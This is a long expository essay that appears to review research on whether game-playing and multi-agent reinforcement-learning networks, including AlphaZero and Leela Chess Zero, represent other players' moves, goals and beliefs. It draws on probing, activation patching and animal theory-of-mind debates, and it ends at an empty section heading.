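# Representations of other agents' goals and beliefs in game-playing and multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

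## What does it mean for a game-playing network to represent another agent?

Computer programs now learn chess, Go, poker and many cooperative games by playing them repeatedly while a training procedure adjusts a neural network based on the results. Nearly all of these games involve another player. A chess engine plays against an opponent, a poker agent bets against players whose cards it cannot see, and a cooperative agent has to fit its actions to a partner's. Information about what the other player holds, wants, thinks or is about to do would often help the agent. Whether the agent has such information depends on its activations, the numbers its network computes on the way from input to output. The questions are whether some of these activations represent something about the other player and whether the agent's choice depends on them.

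Agents trained without human text are a clearer test case than language models. People often write about what others want, know and wrongly believe, so a language model that encodes beliefs may have learned to do so from that writing. An agent trained only by playing a game had no such writing to learn from, but its designers can still build in a distinction between itself and its opponent. They did so with AlphaZero, DeepMind's engine for chess, Go and shogi, which was trained without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes an input format that lists the opponent's pieces separately from the agent's own.

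### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and then faces the next situation. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In chess, the only reward that matters comes at the end of the game and depends on the result.

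The two parts of the network that matter most are the policy network, which turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its actions, and the value network, which estimates how well the game will end for the agent. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) defines value relative to the policies of all the players, so a weak position is worth more against an opponent who often makes mistakes. A value network's estimates therefore partly reflect the players it trained with, even if nothing in its activations varies with who they are.

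In self-play, the players are copies of the agent or past versions of it (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). AlphaZero starts from random settings and plays itself. Before each training move, it runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. Training then shifts the policy output towards the move probabilities from the search, and the value output towards the game's actual result. The updated network generates the next batch of games. McGrath and colleagues followed this loop for a million training steps.

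Go has perfect information, meaning that both players see every stone and every past move. The board contains everything relevant to what an ideal opponent would do next. Texas Hold'em poker has imperfect information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see, so the same bet in the same visible situation can come from a strong hand or a bluff.

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that scores highest against a particular opponent strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium play, to an opponent who plays the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which scores 0 on average against any opponent. If a player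 instead chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always choose paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. That player's exploitability is 0.25 points per round.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy similarly guarantees at least a certain average score, whoever the opponent is. A network could therefore in principle play such a game very well without encoding anything about its particular opponent's habits, though in poker it would still have to account for the cards the opponent might hold. Equilibrium strategies don't offer this guarantee when players need to coordinate. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and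 so is everyone driving on the right, but two drivers who follow different conventions could collide.

### What a network could encode about another player

Researchers have long built explicit models of other players into their agents. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define such a model as a function that takes some of the history of the interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent: its future actions, its class of behaviour, its goals and plans. A network like AlphaZero's has no separate component of this sort. If it contains a model of the opponent at all, the model lies somewhere among the activations, and it could be more or less rich. Roughly from least to most, a network could encode:

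1. The other player's next move. A mapping from situations to likely actions is enough for this, and such a mapping is behaviour prediction.
2. Its type, meaning a lasting property such as skill, speed, style or preferred goal. (Game theorists use the word more broadly, for private information of any kind.)
3. The private facts it holds, such as its cards.
4. Its goal, in a form that predicts its actions in new situations. A label that sorts partners into those who go for apples and those who go for pears only identifies a type. Goal attribution would also predict what the apple-seeker does when somebody moves the apples.
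5. Its beliefs: what it takes to be true, separately from what is true.

Reinforcement learning researchers use "belief" for an agent's own probabilities about whatever it cannot see. A poker agent that gives its opponent a 30% chance of holding an ace has a belief about the opponent's cards, but that alone does not mean it represents anything the opponent believes. In theory, though, an ideal player needs to represent other agents' beliefs too. A single agent in a partly hidden world can summarize everything it needs from its past as probabilities over the state of the world. With a second agent present, these are not enough, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out. The second agent's future actions depend on what it has seen, so the first also needs probabilities over the second's history, then over the second's probabilities about the first's history, and so on without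 end. A real network can at most approximate the first few levels, and may do well enough with none.

### When encoding another player pays

Training rewards results, regardless of how the network gets them. It favors encoding a fact about another player only if that fact differs between training episodes and the best action depends on it.

Suppose an agent and a partner each choose left or right, and the agent scores 1 if they choose different sides and 0 otherwise. A type A partner goes left with probability 0.8, a type B partner with probability 0.2, and the types are equally common. An agent with no information about the type sees a partner who goes left half the time, so any policy scores 0.5 on average. An agent that knows the type can go right with A and left with B, and scores 0.8 on average. But if every training partner is type A, an agent that always goes right also averages 0.8,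 so representing the type would not improve its score.

Variety among partners is not enough on its own, either. If type B goes left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the partners still differ and an observer could still learn to tell them apart, but going right is now the better choice with both. An agent that knows its partner's type therefore earns 0.7, the same as one that ignores it.

Nayebi (2026) proves a general version of this in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Regret is the share of the achievable score that an agent fails to get. For the type-blind agent in the original game, it is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375. Suppose an agent's memory does not distinguish between two histories that call for opposite choices, one where an outcome has probability at least ½ + γ and one where it has probability at most ½ − γ. Then its average regret is at least q × c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)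 and q is how often the failure to distinguish them matters. In the example, γ is 0.3 and q is 1, so the bound is 0.375, which equals the type-blind agent's regret. An agent with lower regret must distinguish the two kinds of partner somewhere in its memory.

The theorem implies only that the agent must distinguish partners for whom right is the better choice from partners for whom left is. The agent need not store the figure 0.8, let alone anything like the idea of a character trait. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

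The agent also needs a way to find out its partner's type. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses the term "response incentive" for cases where every optimal policy must respond to some variable, which requires both a reason and a means to respond. In the left-right game, the means could be the partner's earlier choices. An agent that sees one choice and takes the opposite side scores 0.68. If it sees three choices and takes the side opposite the majority, it scores about 0.74, and with longer observation the score approaches 0.8. The 0.68 policy only requires remembering one move, so an agent can get much of the benefit of knowing the type from a very crude substitute.

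Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do badly if both defect. Each agent played half its training episodes against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed opponents, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating. Agents received no label identifying their opponent. Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. Play collapsed into mutual defection when the experimenters trained each agent against only one other learner. It also collapsed when they kept the mixture but gave the agent its opponent's identity at the start, so that it had nothing to infer.

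In a separate run, an agent trained only against the random fixed opponents adapted its play during an episode until it reached the best response to its opponent. This is good evidence that training against varied opponents produces agents that identify which opponent they are facing. But all these results measure behaviour and don't show what the networks encoded. To find that out, researchers need to vary the partners, or the agent's influence over them, and then examine the activations.

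### Looking inside: probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen variable from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues, for instance, tested whether AlphaZero's network encodes a mate threat, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate in one move. They took positions from human games, computed whether each contained such a threat, ran the positions through the network and recorded the 16,384 activations at the end of each layer. They then trained a probe to predict "threat" or "no threat" from a weighted sum of those activations and tested it on positions not used in training, where its accuracy rose through the layers.

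A probe's accuracy means little by itself. The chess position already determines whether there is a mate threat, and no layer can add information that the input lacks, so a probe measures how easily a simple model can extract the answer. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw input. If that probe does as well, the network's computation hasn't made the answer easier to extract.

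A second control uses an untrained network, since even random layers mix the input in ways that a probe can exploit. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, to predict where the third move of the best line lands. This move is the engine's own follow-up after the opponent's reply. On puzzles that the network solves, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked the probe itself by training it on scrambled labels, which it can only memorise, and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

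Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes recovered a property that the network did not need for its training task. The left-right agent trained only with type A partners could easily produce this result. If its input includes the partner's past choices, its activations may carry traces of them, and a probe could distinguish type A partners from type B even though the agent always goes right. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

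Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrite a few chosen activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the model uses those activations to carry the identity of the landmark. The two sentences are otherwise alike, so the shift cannot come from the language or the grammar. For the same reason, the test does not show how the model represents anything the two inputs share.

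Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are enough to restore it, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Some networks also have backup components that take over when the usual one fails, so a patch can have little effect even when it targets the right component.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, used both probing and patching on a network trained to predict the joint output of two simple random automata, each reacting to the other. Probes recovered an ideal observer's probabilities over the hidden memory of each automaton almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect). The researchers described this evidence as correlational, and then patched the network's activations. Replacing the activations for one automaton with those from a different history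 closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the one implied by the swapped-in probabilities, although steering was harder with some other pairs of automata. The network only predicted the automata's outputs and did not play a game. The "beliefs" are also an observer's beliefs about the automata, which have no beliefs themselves.

For the left-right agent, the matching experiment would copy activations from an episode with a type A partner into one with a type B partner. If the agent switches from left to right, its choice depends on the information in those activations. The patch has to be narrow, because replacing the agent's whole memory would trivially change its choice. The experiment also needs a control of the kind that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends, in which patching unrelated activations should not change the choice. Even if both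 results are as expected, the activations might represent the partner's type, the partner's goal of reaching the left side, or a running count of left turns. All three lead to the same choice in this game, so distinguishing them would require a situation in which they lead to different choices.

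## What would separate a model of a mind from a prediction of behaviour?

Psychologists faced this problem with chimpanzees decades before anyone could look inside a game-playing network. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", that is, whether it attributes mental states to others. Call and Tomasello (2008) point out that the 1978 study itself was about whether chimpanzees understand human goals.

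According to Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, an animal with a theory of mind has concepts such as "see", "want" and "believe", and uses them to predict and explain behaviour. Suppose a chimpanzee called Al judges that another, Bert, can see a predator, because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing stands between them. If Al has the concept of seeing, he infers from these conditions a further fact, that Bert sees the predator, and uses it to explain why Bert runs. If Al only expects chimpanzees in such conditions to run, he is predicting behaviour. Al's own behaviour would look the same in both cases.

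### Rules that pass the same tests

In a series of experiments, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello made pairs of chimpanzees compete for food. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other across a room where an experimenter hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate approached the food more often if the dominant had not watched the hiding. In a control condition, both animals watched the hiding, and the experimenter then moved the food. The subordinate was more likely to search if it alone had seen the move. This looks like reasoning about what the dominant knows. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) describes giving the same task to learning agents.

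Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that a rule would work just as well: stay away if that dominant was present and facing the food when the food reached its current place. The rule also covers the control condition. To conclude that the dominant knows where the food is, the subordinate must first notice that the dominant was there and facing it, and it can predict the dominant's behaviour directly from that. Povinelli and Vonk conclude that better controls won't separate the two explanations as long as the animal has to infer the mental state from something observable. The rules can also be sophisticated, since they suppose that chimpanzees form abstract categories such as "threat display" and predict what usually follows.

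Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, reasons that because nobody is telepathic, all mind reading has to begin with behaviour and its surroundings. He therefore treats it as a special kind of behaviour reading, one that uses an intervening variable, a single internal state that links many different cues to many different actions. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes this proposal as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept.

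An internal variable for what a rival knows can require fewer links than separate rules. Suppose an animal has four cues that a rival knows where some food is, and this matters for three decisions: whether to approach, whether to hide food elsewhere and whether to follow the rival. Separate rules need a link from every cue to every decision, which makes 12. A variable for "the rival knows" needs four links in and three links out, which makes seven. With 20 cues and 10 decisions, the numbers are 200 and 30. The variable should also help the animal apply what it learns. If it picks up a new cue while deciding whether to approach, it should immediately use that cue in the other decisions too. An animal with separate rules would have to learn the new link for each decision.

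Povinelli and Vonk argue that a mind reader needs behavioural categories as well as mental ones, so an explanation without the mental ones is simpler. *Snipping or Editing?* notes that both sides appeal to parsimony, the mind-reading side because a single hypothesis unifies many behaviours and the other side because its explanation omits a variable. I don't think simplicity can settle the disagreement.

 

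Heyes makes the related point that even if one hypothesis were simpler, someone would still have to show that the simpler process is more likely in this part of nature.

A more serious difficulty is that an intervening variable need not stand for anything mental. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill concedes this in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*. What another animal has swallowed, which is not a mental state, could also link its earlier behaviour to its later behaviour. Finding one internal variable behind many predictions is therefore good evidence that an agent is not using a list of separate rules, but it does not show what the variable represents.

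### The goggles test

Heyes proposed an experiment that removes the observable cue. Chimpanzees first try on two pairs of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, that differ on the outside only in rim colour. They never see anyone else wearing them. They also learn a separate task in which two trainers each point at a container, and only the trainer who stayed in the room while the food was hidden points at the right one. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay in the room, one wearing the opaque goggles and the other the see-through pair. A chimpanzee with the concept "see" should follow the trainer in the see-through pair. The experimenters don't reward either choice over the other, so the chimpanzee can't learn the answer during the test.

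Povinelli and Vonk describe a version with red and blue buckets, and state two conditions for any such test: the cue must be arbitrary, and the animal must never have seen how others behave when the cue is present. These conditions exclude any rule learned from watching others. An animal could still pass without any concept of seeing, because if it had failed to find things while wearing red-rimmed goggles, it could expect anyone else wearing them to fail too. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a recent experiment in which dogs did not show even this expectation.

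Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, objects to the critics' standard of evidence. Halina argues that the experiments severely test the mind-reading hypothesis, meaning that it would probably fail them if it were false, but do not severely test the behaviour-reading alternative. The alternative therefore gains little support from merely fitting the results. Cameron Buckner, another philosopher in the symposium, objects that critics can write a new rule for nearly any result. This suggests that a fair way to handle rules in networks, too, is to state the rule first and then find a situation in which it predicts a different action.

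### Tracking beliefs without a full concept of belief

Call and Tomasello, quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, gave a definite yes, in a broad sense, to Premack and Woodruff's question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, but thought that chimpanzees probably do not understand false beliefs. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) reports that great apes have since passed a false-belief test designed for infants, which measures where the subject looks in anticipation of someone's action. Critics replied that general mechanisms of attention and memory could have directed the apes' gaze.

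Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, take a position between rules and full belief attribution. They propose that infants and animals succeed on some of these tasks through an efficient but inflexible capacity for tracking belief-like states, and that humans keep this capacity and later develop a more flexible one that takes more effort. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, work out what the simpler capacity might track. Their central notion is registration. An individual registers an object at a place if it most recently encountered the object there.

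Tracking registrations is enough to predict that someone will look for a marble where they last saw it, even if someone else has since moved it. It gives the wrong prediction when the person's mistake is about identity. Lois Lane last encountered Superman at the newspaper office, where he works as Clark Kent, so anyone tracking only her registrations would expect her to look for Superman there. She won't, because she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. Butterfill points to an experiment in which younger children failed to track false beliefs about identity, and treats such failures as a possible sign that someone is tracking only registrations.

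### An example in a grid world

In a small hypothetical grid world, there is an apple in the left alcove and a pear in the right one. A partner looks at both, walks behind a wall and comes back to take one. The agent scores if it ends up in the other alcove, as in the left-right game, so its choice shows which way it predicts the partner will go. During training, every partner wants the apple and neither fruit is moved.

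At least three kinds of prediction fit this training perfectly:

- A behaviour rule: the partner goes to the alcove where the apple was when the partner went behind the wall.
- A goal model: the partner takes the shortest available path to the fruit it wants, wherever that fruit is now.
- A belief model: the partner takes the shortest path to wherever it takes that fruit to be.

The goal model resembles one that *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes for infants watching a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. If the large circle is the goal and the rectangle is an obstacle, jumping is the sensible route. Once the rectangle is gone, the small circle should go straight to the large one. This prediction uses the goal and the actual layout, without attributing any beliefs to the small circle.

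The three differ when the fruits switch places while the partner is behind the wall. In the last case below, the agent has watched this partner choose pears in earlier episodes.

| Situation | Behaviour rule | Goal model | Belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | Left | Left | Left |
| The fruits trade places, and the wall blocks the partner's view | Left | Right | Left |
| The fruits trade places, and the partner watches through a glass wall | Left | Right | Right |
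| The fruits trade places, the wall blocks the partner's view, and the partner wants the pear | Left | Left | Right |

The case with the opaque wall and the apple-seeker is the classic false-belief test, and by itself it does not separate the belief model from the behaviour rule. A critic could also write a longer rule, under which the partner goes to where it last clearly saw the fruit it usually takes. This rule makes the same predictions as the belief model in all four situations. But applying it requires tracking the partner's usual fruit and where the partner last saw it. That is very close to a goal plus a registration, so calling it a mere behaviour rule would hide how much structure it has.

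Belief attribution would go further than registration by including what the partner can infer. Suppose the partner has learned that there is always one fruit of each kind, looks only into the right alcove, and sees the pear. It can infer that the apple is on the left without having seen it there. A belief model that includes this inference predicts that a partner seeking the apple will go left, while registration gives no location for the apple.

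The goggles test can be adapted to these agents. The agent first plays alone among red walls, which block its view, and blue walls, which it can see through. Then, for the first time, it meets a partner behind one of these walls. If it correctly acts differently when the wall is red than when it is blue, it cannot have learned the difference by watching partners.

### Five tests for a network

Researchers had to infer intervening variables in chimpanzees from behaviour, but in a neural network they can look for the variable in the activations and change it. The dispute over animals suggests five tests for any activations that seem to encode another agent's mental state.

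1. *Causal use.* Changing the encoding changes the action as predicted. If researchers replace activations for "the partner takes the apple to be on the left" with those for "on the right", the agent should move from the right alcove to the left one. An agent that merely starts to play badly does not pass.
2. *New agents.* The encoding works for players the network never met in training. A probe fitted on some partners should still read the right answer with others, and patches should have the same effect. This matters especially after self-play, where the agent's own policy already predicts its partners well.
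3. *Divergence.* The encoding follows what the other agent takes to be true when that is false. The opaque and glass walls make a good comparison, because the fruits end up in the same places and only the partner's view differs. Activations that encode only the apple's real location would be the same in both.
4. *Combination.* Belief and goal are separate, and jointly fix the prediction. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, explains why both are necessary: behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and the other way round.
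5. *Transfer.* The same encoding serves a different task. After learning to avoid the partner, the agent might have to meet it, or put the apple back before it returns. Researchers could freeze the encoding and train only the layers that read from it.

The grid world allows a particularly clear test of whether a model combines goals and beliefs to predict behaviour. Suppose the observed agent wants the apple and believes that the apple is on the left and the pear on the right, so the model predicts left. Replacing only the represented goal with "wants the pear" should change the prediction to right, and so should replacing only the represented belief with "the apple is on the right and the pear on the left". Replacing both should return the prediction to left. If both sets of activations merely carried the predicted direction, replacing both would give right, because each replacement would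 carry "right". *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual formal models of human mind reading in the same terms, with belief and desire as separate causes of action.

Transfer tests the output side of Whiten's intervening variable, where one state guides many actions. Buckner suggests a test for the input side, in which an animal counts as representing the mental state itself, rather than a fixed set of cues, if it can keep learning new cues as signs of that state. For the agent, a new cue might be a lamp that lights up whenever the partner can see the alcoves.

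A behaviour rule can pass the tests of causal use and new agents. A goal model can also pass the transfer test, but it fails the divergence test. A model that tracks registrations as well as goals could pass all five tests, as long as the partner is mistaken only about where things are. Passing the tests with mistakes about location therefore wouldn't show that a network can handle mistakes about identity, or beliefs that the partner reached by inference.

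### Beliefs and outdated maps

A network could pass the divergence test without encoding anything specific to minds. A control could replace the partner with a delivery cart that drives to wherever a printed map shows the apple, and swap the fruits after the map is printed. The map would then be wrong in the same way the partner was. Psychologists use a photograph for this control. Someone photographs an object, the object is moved, and the participant is asked where it is in the photograph. If the same activations handle both the cart and the partner, and activations patched from one case work in the other, the network encodes that some record is out of date. "Belief" would then be a more specific label than the evidence supports.

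In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found a group of attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers altered these heads' outputs while the model read belief stories. A change computed from stories about outdated photographs shifted the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), compared with 20.9 for a change computed from belief stories and 15.6 for one computed from Python programs. The study leaves open whether other parts of the model are specific to beliefs. In humans, by contrast, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false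 beliefs than to false photographs.

Many games contain nothing like a photograph or a map, so researchers would have to add one to run this control on a game-playing agent. Using the same mechanism for these records and for beliefs would not make the agent's predictions about its partner any worse, because a false belief is one kind of outdated record.

### When a behaviour model is good enough

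The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for describing a system's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. According to Heyes, Dennett defends the stance on practical grounds, because such descriptions are easier for people watching animals in the field and give useful clues to the scientists who have to explain the underlying information processing. One could go further and argue that if treating an agent as a mind reader predicts everything it does, perhaps there is nothing more to being a mind reader, and a good enough model of behaviour is a model of a mind.

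The behaviourist William Baum, in a commentary published with Heyes's article, points out that children also have to learn from observable cues, so a standard that rules out chimpanzees because they rely on such cues might rule out people too. The number of possible situations also matters. On a grid of 100 cells, an object can be in any of 100 places, the partner may have last seen it in any of 100, and with four possible goals that makes 40,000 combinations. A network that has trained on a small fraction of them and predicts the rest correctly is unlikely to be using a separate rule for each. The better a behaviour model predicts in new situations, the more likely it is to represent the partner's information and goal separately.

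The argument is much weaker for success on a fixed set of tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes matching people's behaviour from matching the computation behind it. It describes a hypothetical robot whose only instruction is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal touches a mark on its own head after seeing its reflection, without recognising itself.

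If two networks made the same predictions in every possible situation, an argument over which one models minds would be mostly about words. But trained networks rarely agree in every situation. An agent that models its partner's goals and an agent that models its partner's beliefs can score identically for millions of games, until someone moves an apple while the partner isn't looking.

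## Do chess networks represent the opponent's reply?

The value of a chess move depends on the opponent's best reply, so a strong chess network would benefit from information about that reply. Encoding it would be behaviour prediction, the least demanding way to represent another player. Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero.

Probing chess networks for human concepts began with McGrath and colleagues' work on AlphaZero. Their probes, repeated across layers and stages of training, showed where and when each concept became readable. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives the example of the bishop pair (still having both bishops), which was clearest in middle to late layers and very late in training. Concepts like this, and even mate threats, are facts about the position that don't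 depend on the opponent's skill.

Later probing work has also mostly looked for concepts about the board. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a different chess transformer for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, none of which concerns the opponent as a player. Accuracy reached about 85% in early layers and fell to 50–65% in deep ones.

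These networks distinguish the two sides. Leela's input, like AlphaZero's, lists the opponent's pieces separately and rotates the board so that the player to move is always at the same edge. Some networks learn this distinction without this help. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no picture of the board. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) recounts Neel Nanda's finding that a linear probe could read the board state from OthelloGPT's activations once the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to whose turn it was, instead of black and white.

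Du and colleagues trained their own OthelloGPT on games of random legal moves, and their probes for "own" and "enemy" discs also became more accurate through the layers. Random players have no strategy or goal to model, but the network still had to track whose discs were whose to determine which moves were legal. Marking pieces as "mine" or "theirs" is therefore not a model of a player.

### How Leela reads the board

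Leela normally combines its network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network alone, so any looking ahead had to happen in one pass through its 15 layers. The network is still a strong player without search. A Lichess account running a slightly smaller one this way has reached ratings above 2600, far beyond most amateurs.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate set of activations for each one. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has 768 activations, which every layer updates, and attention heads carry information from any square to any other. The network scores each possible move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The score for moving a rook from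 d4 to h4, for example, depends only on the final activations of d4 and h4.

This layout makes Leela unusually convenient to study. If Leela tends to store information about a move at the squares involved, researchers can look for a future move by examining the square where the piece would land.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and comes with its principal variation, the line of play in which both sides choose their best moves. To find puzzles that were hard to solve by surface patterns, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded any puzzle in which the weak network gave more than 10% probability to one of the solver's moves, or in which Leela gave one of them less than 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the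 line would be close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that chooses the knight move for that reason should have some representation of the rook moving to h4.

To test this with activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each board. They generated hundreds of small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn, and looked for one that pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while barely affecting the weak network. A change like this matters for reasons that simple pattern matching mostly misses. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original one, one square and layer at a time, and measured how far the winning move's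 log odds fell. (The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).)

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The deliberately strict comparison was the largest effect in each puzzle among all the other squares, excluding only the altered square and the first move's target. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's target in the middle ones, and the first move's target at the end, where the network scores its moves.

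One attention head seems to carry much of the information. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect of any single head. This head often passes information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which is equivalent to a probability falling from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

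Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. A "rook head", for example, connects squares a rook could travel between. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square, which should hide the consequences of that move from the rest of the network. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

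Their probe predicts where the third move will land with 92% accuracy, which indicates that the activations identify that move's destination and don't merely mark a square as important. Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela uses a representation of its own future move in these puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles that make looking ahead likely, and they don't claim that Leela does it in every position.

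### The missing second move

Patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect. By the same reasoning, this square should matter too, because the rook's mate on h4 depends on the pawn having captured on g6. A network that has found the mate must in some way have taken the capture into account. Jenner and colleagues write that they are unsure why patching this square had no comparable effect, and offer two possible explanations.

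One is that the opponent's move is usually obvious in these puzzles. The filter nearly guarantees this, because it kept only puzzles where even the weak network found the reply. An obvious reply is also likely to be the same on the original and altered boards, and patching would then miss it even if Leela uses it.

The other suggestion is that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move worse. A patch that hides the rook's mate should lower the probability of giving up the knight, because the move then looks like a blunder. But if a patch hides the pawn's capture, the knight appears to be safe on g6, and the move looks at least as good as before. The experiment measures falls in the winning move's log odds, so it is poorly suited to finding a representation whose loss would make the move more attractive.

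In 83% of the puzzles (47% before filtering), the first and second moves land on the same square, because the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. A patch on that square affects both moves at once, so only the remaining 17%, or about 3,800 puzzles, can separate them. The second move's square did not stand out in these puzzles either. But they also gave the weakest evidence of looking ahead at all, since the other effects were generally weaker and cutting L12H12's special connection did less than cutting all the rest.

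Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by this kind of overlap. In the study's notation, 112 means the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while 123 means all three squares differ. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the target square of the fifth move, which is also the solver's, reduced the winning move's log odds. The seventh move had a small effect and seemed close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead. The opponent's moves, the second and fourth, played no significant direct role in any group where they had a square of their own.

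In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, however, probes identified both the solver's and the opponent's moves with high accuracy, usually highest at layer 13. Some of this accuracy does not come from training, because probes on a randomly initialised network also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones.

The fourth move in the line, played by the opponent, was harder to read than the fifth, played by the solver, which is odd if Leela works through a line one move at a time. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The filter could also explain the result. It required the second move to be obvious but not the fourth, so the opponent may sometimes have had several equally good defences there, all leading to the same fifth move.

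The opponent's reply seems to affect Leela's computation, even though patching the reply's square does not reveal this. The third move's target mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved (112), less when all three squares differed, and least when the solver's next move landed where the opponent had just moved (122). The fifth move showed the same order. L12H12 also mattered most in the 112 group. So Leela processes a line differently depending on where the reply lands. It may represent the reply, or training may have produced separate machinery for sacrifices because they look distinctive.

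Cruz then looked for evidence that Leela considers more than one line. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions, which included Leela giving at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and at least 70% to a single reply within each line. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the two lines compete. The experiment therefore shows that Leela considers alternatives for its own move, but leaves open whether it ever considers several opponent replies to the same move.

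### Features for the opponent's threats

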